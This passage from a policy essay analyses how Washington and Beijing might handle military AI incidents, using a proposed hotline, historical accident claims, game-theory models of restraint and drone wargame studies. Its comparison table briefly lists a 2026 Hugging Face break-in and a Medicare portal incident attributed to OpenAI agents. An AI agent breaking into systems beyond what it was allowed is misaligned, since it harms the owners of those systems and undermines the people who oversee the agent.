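Chinese officials have described the danger of accidents much as American officials have. In a 2021 position paper on military AI quoted by Lonergan, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. According to China's account of the September summit, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which "must be kept under human control."

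Chinese officials also regard AI as a military necessity. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that same month that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. A government can want a weapon and still fear its malfunctions, but these positions suggest that China will accept notices and general principles more readily than limits on what it deploys. The same is probably true of the United States. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

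China also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Xiao Qian, another Chinese participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, explains that Beijing sees American export controls as an attempt to contain China's AI development, and that the resulting mistrust leaves little room for cooperation. The United States tightened those controls again three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Chinese engineers asked to explain how a model failed may reasonably wonder whether their answers will help the United States write the next round of controls.

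The US and Chinese bureaucracies do not match well. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States has no single equivalent, and the Treasury has led the recent talks. Having economic officials run the channel may have made it easier to agree on, but it could be a disadvantage in an emergency, when the people on duty have to understand both a missile launch and a neural network.

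### Whether anyone would answer, or believe the answer

Carla Freeman explained China's silence in 2023 by saying that Chinese officials wait for the leadership to decide. A new US-China hotline could go unanswered for the same reason. An AI incident would probably lengthen the wait, since the leadership would also want technical findings.

The two governments could partly avoid this by agreeing on the text of the first message in advance. A duty officer would have standing permission to fill in the time, place and type of system and send the message. The officer on the other side would have permission only to confirm receipt. This would separate sharing basic facts from deciding how to respond, though it would not make Chinese officers willing to discuss a crisis. It would work only if leaders in Beijing gave up control of that first message, and Freeman's account of the system gives little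 reason to expect that they would.

A guilty government could also use the channel to deceive or stall. If China had ordered the patrol boat to fire, it could report a malfunction, promise an investigation and use the delay to move more boats into position. Suppose, as in the first section, that 20 of 100 incidents are deliberate, and that owners send the message "we are investigating" after 60% of accidents and 50% of deliberate acts. Receiving the message then lowers the probability that the incident was deliberate only from 20% to about 17%, so delaying defensive preparations because of it would be a mistake.

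The channel would be more useful if its messages described steps the other side could check. For example, if the owner says it is recalling every boat of that type, the other side can use satellites and nearby ships to confirm that it does. If owners complete such recalls after 50% of accidents and 10% of deliberate acts, a recall lowers the probability of a deliberate act to about 5%. An attacker who wanted only one shot could still recall its boats, so a recall is stronger evidence against a wider attack than against a single act of intimidation. The recall would also make the sea safer whether or not the act was deliberate.

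An honest message is also risky, because a government that reports losing control of its boats reveals to its rival that they are temporarily unreliable. This is only embarrassing in peacetime, but in a crisis over Taiwan, a commander might advise saying nothing for fear that the rival would use the opportunity to attack.

The channel could help even if neither side believes everything it hears. Lonergan argues that confidence-building measures can lower the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. Lonergan also argues that the proposed channel would not restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power. That limits what it can achieve, but also makes it easier to accept, because neither country would have to give up a weapon or let inspectors in.

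*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Using the channel regularly would let officials find out who answers, how long a reply takes and which terms cause confusion, and it would also produce a record. If China reported 30 minor incidents over three years, and American radar or network logs matched 28 of the reports, American officials would have some basis for judging the next report. A dishonest government could exploit such a record once, but only after reporting real failures for years.

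The US and Chinese governments have so far discussed using the channel only for serious incidents. If they set a high threshold, they may go years without using it, and the first real message would come from an official whom nobody on the other side had ever heard from. Reporting small incidents would get officials used to hearing from each other, but it would also bring many trivial notices and give each side more chances to learn about the other's weaknesses. The governments could begin with incidents the other side would probably notice anyway, such as drones losing their links near a foreign ship, and also send regular test messages with no content.

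## When accident cooperation survives without proof of intent

Even with a well-run channel between them, Washington and Beijing could rarely prove that an incident was unintended. But governments have often held back from retaliating even when they lacked such proof, and game theory helps explain when they can do so without too much risk.

### Ten incidents compared

| Incident | Who called it an accident | Who held the main evidence | Did the other side believe it? | What followed |
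| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | United States | United States: the ship's data and crew | No | Payment to families in 1996 |
| Embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | United States | United States: target files and officers | No | Attacks on American missions, then compensation |
| Stuxnet, about 2007-2010 | Nobody, but Iran's engineers had reason to assume faults | Iran: the infected controllers | Not applicable | Iran replaced centrifuges and kept enriching |
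| RQ-170 drone, 2011 | United States | Iran: the wreck. United States: flight data | No, Iran claimed credit | No known retaliation |
| BrahMos missile, 2022 | India | India: launch records. Pakistan: wreckage | Never fully | Pakistan held its fire |
| Chinese balloon, 2023 | China | United States: flight track and wreckage. China: operators' records | No, then partly | Shootdown, canceled visit, export restrictions |
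| Drones over Poland, 2025 | Belarus, while Russia denied targeting Poland | Poland: debris and radar tracks. Russia: planned routes | Not by Poland | Consultations and stronger air defenses |
| Drones over the Baltic states and Finland, 2026 | Ukraine | Baltic states and Finland: debris and radar tracks. Ukraine: planned routes | Yes | Apologies, more shootdowns |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI: agents' transcripts. Hugging Face: intrusion logs | Mostly | Outside investigation |
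| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI: agents' records | Yes | Apology and government review |

Six of these claims went to rivals, who at first rejected or doubted all of them. The other three went to partners, who largely accepted them. The evidence was not clearly better in those three cases, so the relationship between the two sides probably mattered more than the evidence.

Those who claimed an accident usually held the records that could have supported the claim. The balloon is the main exception and the only case in which a rival later came closer to accepting that it was an accident.

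Stuxnet is a different kind of exception because it was a deliberate attack that the victim could mistake for a fault. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, call this a detection failure. They distinguish it from a false alarm, in which a government perceives an attack that did not happen, and from misidentification, in which it blames the wrong attacker. A government that wrongly rejects an honest claim of accident is acting on a kind of false alarm.

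Disbelief did not lead to war in any of the six disputes between rivals. This record is encouraging but biased, because historians tend to classify an incident that did lead to war as a cause of that war. In February 1898 the American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbor, killing about 260 people. Spain, which ruled Cuba, denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, but the United States refused. An American naval inquiry blamed a mine, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A US Navy study in 1976 concluded that the cause was probably a fire in a coal bunker. The countries were already in conflict over Cuba's fight for independence, but the case shows that a rejected claim of accident can contribute to a war.

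### Why a rival might hold back without believing

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high, but can't see what the others produce. If the price falls, either demand was weak or somebody cheated. The firms can still keep their agreement if, whenever the price drops below a certain level, they all produce more for a fixed period and then return to the agreed limits.

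If price wars last long enough, cheating doesn't pay, so nobody cheats. Every price war therefore begins because of weak demand, and the firms know this. They have to fight it anyway, because a firm that expected the others to excuse low prices would start to cheat.

Rival militaries can therefore maintain restraint without proof of intent, but doing so means sometimes punishing accidents. They respond to the incident itself, whatever either side believes about its cause.

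### A worked example

Suppose that two rivals choose in each round between restraint and secretly probing the other's defenses. The payoffs are invented for illustration:

- If both show restraint, each gets 3.
- If one probes a restrained rival, the prober gets 5 and the rival gets 0.
- If both are hostile, each gets 1.

Neither side sees the other's choice, but both see incidents, such as a drone crossing a border. An incident occurs with probability *e* if both show restraint and with the higher probability *q* if one of them probes. Each incident triggers *T* rounds of open hostility, after which both sides return to restraint. A payoff one round later is worth *d* times as much as the same payoff now.

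Let *G* be the amount by which a relationship of restraint, including its occasional hostile phases, is worth more than permanent hostility. The condition for restraint then follows in four steps:

1. An incident replaces restraint with *T* hostile rounds, beginning in the next round. At that point the loss is *(1 − d^T)G*.
2. A probe gains 2 immediately, because it pays 5 instead of 3, and raises the chance of an incident by *q − e*. Probing is therefore not worthwhile if *d(q − e)(1 − d^T)G ≥ 2*.
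3. A round of restraint pays 2 more than a round of hostility, but an accident may interrupt the relationship. So *G = 2 + dG − de(1 − d^T)G*, which gives *G = 2 ÷ [1 − d + de(1 − d^T)]*.
4. Substituting this into the condition in step 2 and simplifying gives

*d(1 − d^T)(q − 2e) ≥ 1 − d*

With these payoffs, a period of hostility can deter probing only if probing makes incidents more than twice as likely as they are under mutual restraint. Otherwise the left side is zero or negative, and no period is long enough.

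Let *d* be 0.95, *e* be 0.1 and *q* be 0.4. Restraint holds if each incident triggers at least 6 rounds of hostility. The result changes quickly if a third party also causes incidents, for example by spoofing drones, and the rivals can't tell these incidents from their own. If the third party does this independently in 10% of rounds, *e* rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 and *q* to 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46.

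| Rounds in which a third party causes an incident | *e* | *q* | Shortest hostility that works | Share of rounds spent in hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.40 | 6 rounds | 38% |
| 5% | 0.145 | 0.43 | 10 rounds | 59% |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.46 | 21 rounds | 80% |
| 12% | 0.208 | 0.472 | 55 rounds | 92% |
| 15% | 0.235 | 0.49 | None | Restraint fails |

At 10%, the rivals can still sustain restraint, but they spend four-fifths of their time hostile over incidents neither meant to cause. At 15%, even permanent hostility after the first incident would not deter probing, because an incident is likely to end the restraint soon anyway. A third party can therefore turn two rivals against each other by making incidents so common that they reveal little about who is probing, without having to convince either rival that the other is guilty.

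### How much to forgive

A simpler rule is tit-for-tat, in which each side begins with restraint and then copies the other's previous move. It works well if nobody makes mistakes. But *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that it does drastically worse even when mistakes are very rare. One accidental hostile act leads to a reprisal, which leads to another, and only a second mistake can end the series. With the payoffs above, two states that follow tit-for-tat would average 2.25 per round in the long run instead of 3, however rare the mistakes.

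Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity, meaning that a state lets some hostile acts go unanswered. The payoffs determine how many. In the example, a rival that commits one hostile act and then returns to restraint gains 2, but loses 3 if the other side retaliates in the next round. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the rival gains nothing on average if the chance of retaliation is at least two-thirds, so a state can forgive about one hostile act in three. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) tested strategies against each other in a computer tournament with similar noise. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners were quite effective.

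Generosity also works when the probes are secret. Without a third party, the rivals could forgive a third of all incidents at random, but each of the others would then have to trigger 10 rounds of hostility instead of 6.

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson name four sources of uncertainty that complicate arms control: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. A stray missile like the BrahMos involves the last two, because its owner has lost control of it and the country where it lands must work out whether the launch was intended.

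Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, simulated rivals that try to slow an arms race through their actions rather than by negotiating. In one strategy, cautious reciprocity, a state answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one of its own, which limits what it can lose if the gesture was a trick. They assumed some bias in the rivals' perceptions, and note that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible. This is a concern for the US and China, because each already tends to expect the worst of the other.

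### Easy agreements and hard ones

The worked example also suggests why modest agreements survive more easily. If the gain from a probe were 4 instead of 5, restraint would be possible even if a third party caused incidents in 15% of rounds, and 5 rounds of hostility would be enough to sustain it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that most treaties ask states to do little that they would not have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even without enforcement. Those scholars attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or events outside a government's control, and preferred consultation to punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is good, but compare the states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy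 pieces.

In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment can support a cut of at most about 37%.

The good record of agreements on safe distances at sea supports starting with duties that impose little burden, such as giving notice of a lost drone. It does not show that rivals would comply with a ban on, say, planting backdoors in each other's weapons, because the temptation to break such a ban is much greater and breaches are harder to see.

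### What the model leaves out

The rivals in the worked example can't talk, examine evidence or choose a milder penalty. Each of these would help.

A step that falls far short of proving an accident can still make a large difference to whether restraint is worthwhile. Suppose each side excuses an incident if the other then takes a step it can check, such as recalling every boat of the same type. If a restrained state manages this after 50% of incidents and a state that has been probing manages it after 10%, the hostility needed to sustain restraint falls from 21 rounds to 6 when the third-party rate is 10%. Six rounds are also enough at 15%, where restraint had been impossible.

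Payments could help even more, because hostility hurts both sides, whereas compensation takes from one and gives to the other. Suppose the state whose system caused the incident always pays the other, whatever the reason. At 15% interference, a payment of about 8.3, or nearly three rounds' worth of mutual restraint, would deter probing without any hostility. A state would rather pay that than lose the relationship. As with strict liability in law, the two sides would have to agree on whose system did the damage but not on anyone's intent. The American payments after Belgrade worked somewhat like this, although the two governments negotiated the amounts afterwards. With a fixed tariff, however, a victim could stage incidents to collect money, and money may not be enough when people have died.

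Other omissions make the model too optimistic. The third party in it is a fixed source of trouble, but a real one would choose when to act. Baliga and colleagues show that when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the others become less suspect and therefore more aggressive too. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, hiding behind a country that was already a likely suspect. By the same reasoning, the worse US-China relations become, the easier it is for others to attack either country and let the other take the blame.

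Victims can also blame the wrong country when no one has tried to frame it. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while it was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators first attributed the intrusions to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

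The model also assumes that each side knows what the other wants. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes *mistrust*, which is doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities, from *misperception*, which is an imperfect view of its actions, and *misunderstanding*, which is uncertainty about what each side thinks the other believes. The example contains only misperception. In an earlier model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, described by Baliga and colleagues, a side does not know whether the other side or its own predecessors started a conflict. Peace returns only when someone tries a peaceful move to see whether the other side responds.

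Finally, hostile rounds in the model end on schedule. In reality, hostility brings more armed encounters, one of which might start a war.

### Better monitoring may not remove the doubt

Better evidence usually helps governments interpret unclear incidents, but it doesn't always make them more certain. Collecting it through inspections also risks exposing military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman see as the main obstacle to arms control.

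O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, explains that a rival is less likely to cheat if it knows it is closely watched, so a false alarm becomes a more plausible explanation for suspicious evidence. Suppose that under weak monitoring a rival would cheat 40% of the time, and that the evidence is four times as likely if it cheated as if it did not. Given the evidence, the probability that it cheated is about 73%. Under better monitoring, the rival might cheat only 8% of the time and the evidence might be ten times as likely if it cheated, which makes the probability about 47%. The government is less sure whether its rival cheated, but it is better off because the rival cheats much less.

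Baliga and colleagues find that some improvements in attribution can weaken deterrence, such as detecting more attacks whose attackers are hard to identify or pursuing too much certainty before responding. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence in their model. They also find that a government able to commit in advance may do best to respond less aggressively when the evidence is especially ambiguous. For accidents, this supports a middle course between ignoring an unexplained incident and treating it as an attack.

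### Ambiguity as a way out

Ambiguity about intent causes problems, but it may also help a leader who does not want to fight, since an incident that could have been an accident is easier to let pass.

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million and said it had done so deliberately. President Trump told reporters he imagined a general or someone else had made a mistake. He also said it would have made a big difference if anyone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack rather than an airstrike. Trump may have believed the shootdown was a mistake, but suggesting it also gave both governments a way to stop escalating.

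*Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) documents how governments that intervene secretly in foreign wars almost always fail to hide it from other major powers. Those powers often keep the secret anyway, because publicity would create pressure at home to escalate. During the Korean War, for example, American leaders concealed clashes with Soviet pilots. Carson calls this collusion, although a Lawfare review notes that he mostly uses the term for tacit cooperation rather than explicit deals.

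Carson's cases are about who took part in a war, not whether an act was accidental, since the pilots on both sides were plainly trying to kill each other. But the cases show that a government can know about a hostile act and choose not to say so. It could also stay silent about a deliberate act that its rival describes as a malfunction.

This is much harder when the public can see the incident. American leaders could hide an air battle over Korea in 1951, but Poland could not have hidden drone debris at 16 locations. A government that publicly accepts a doubtful excuse also risks looking weak or foolish if the truth comes out. If the rival thinks its excuse has worked, it may try again. The victim can reduce this danger by privately telling the rival that it knows what happened.

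### When the victim is a machine

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides the best experimental evidence on restraint after an attack on a drone. The study put 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighboring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three received the same scenario, except that the aircraft was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died.

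None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams chose diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, a higher alert level or a show of force. All three of the other teams recommended a strike, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams are a small sample. But if the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three with the crewed plane is 1 in 35. In a survey of 158 US military officers, respondents also chose milder responses on average to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone did not explain the difference.

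The teams had no doubt that Katunia had fired on purpose, so the wargames did not test how people respond to ambiguity. They still suggest that intent matters less when only a machine is lost. Officers who would not strike back after a plainly hostile shootdown would probably also hold back after one that might have been a mistake.

This does not help much with the patrol boat, which killed three people, because the experts that Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg surveyed judged deadly accidents more harshly when AI was involved.

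### How rarely fear of attack starts a war

An ambiguous incident is most dangerous if the victim concludes that a larger attack is coming and strikes first. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), which Horowitz and colleagues cite, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War in 1967. He counted a war as preemptive if one side attacked mainly because it expected an imminent attack.

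One reason is that striking first harms a state politically. In October 1973 Israel's leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. They decided not to strike first, partly because they needed American support.

This is good evidence that a frightened government does not automatically attack, but it is less reassuring about AI incidents between the United States and China. One of the three wars was among the deadliest in history, so their rarity alone is not much comfort. Reiter counted only wars, which leaves out limited strikes that might follow a mistaken judgment. Leaders in these cases also usually had hours or days to decide, and an AI incident might not allow that much time.

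Shugart argues that the incentives to attack first are unusually strong in the western Pacific. In naval warfare with missiles, the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win, and Chinese doctrine emphasizes sudden attacks to seize control of the air and of information. A commander who believed this might think it riskier to wait for an explanation than to attack. Governments could reduce the pressure to attack first by making their forces better able to survive a first strike, which would help whether or not the next incident was an accident.

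### Does tolerance invite more probing?

One objection to this restraint is that rivals will exploit it, and there is some evidence that they would. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players who expected little retaliation were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. In a talk reported in Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg called this a moral hazard that produces more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

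Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much the number of encounters rises and how much the risk of each one falls. Suppose that two rivals have 5 serious encounters a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 2% chance of leading to a larger conflict. The yearly risk is almost 10%. If drones replace the crewed aircraft, the number of encounters might rise to 30 while the chance of escalation falls to 0.2% each. The yearly risk would then be about 6%. But if the encounters rose to 60, it would be about 11%, higher than with crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also warns that repeated attacks on drones could eventually provoke stronger responses, so the risk per encounter may not stay low.

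Tolerance is also a matter of degree. The teams that lost a drone did not strike, but they responded to the attack with fighter escorts and a higher alert level. These measures make another probe riskier for the rival and don't require proof of the intent behind the last one.

A government can also excuse individual incidents while keeping count of them. In the worked example without a third party, a restrained rival causes an average of 2 incidents in 20 rounds, and one that always probes averages 8. If the victim responds only to 5 or more incidents in 20 rounds, it will punish a restrained rival about 4% of the time and catch one that always probes about 95% of the time. Estonia could apply the same reasoning to stray drones if its radars detect enough of them.

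Counting incidents has weaknesses too. A careful rival could keep its probes just below the limit, and a third party could cause enough incidents to push an innocent rival above it. If a third party causes incidents in 10% of rounds, the chance of wrongly punishing a restrained rival rises from 4% to about 33%. The method also does not help after a single devastating incident, because the victim cannot wait 19 more rounds before deciding how to respond.
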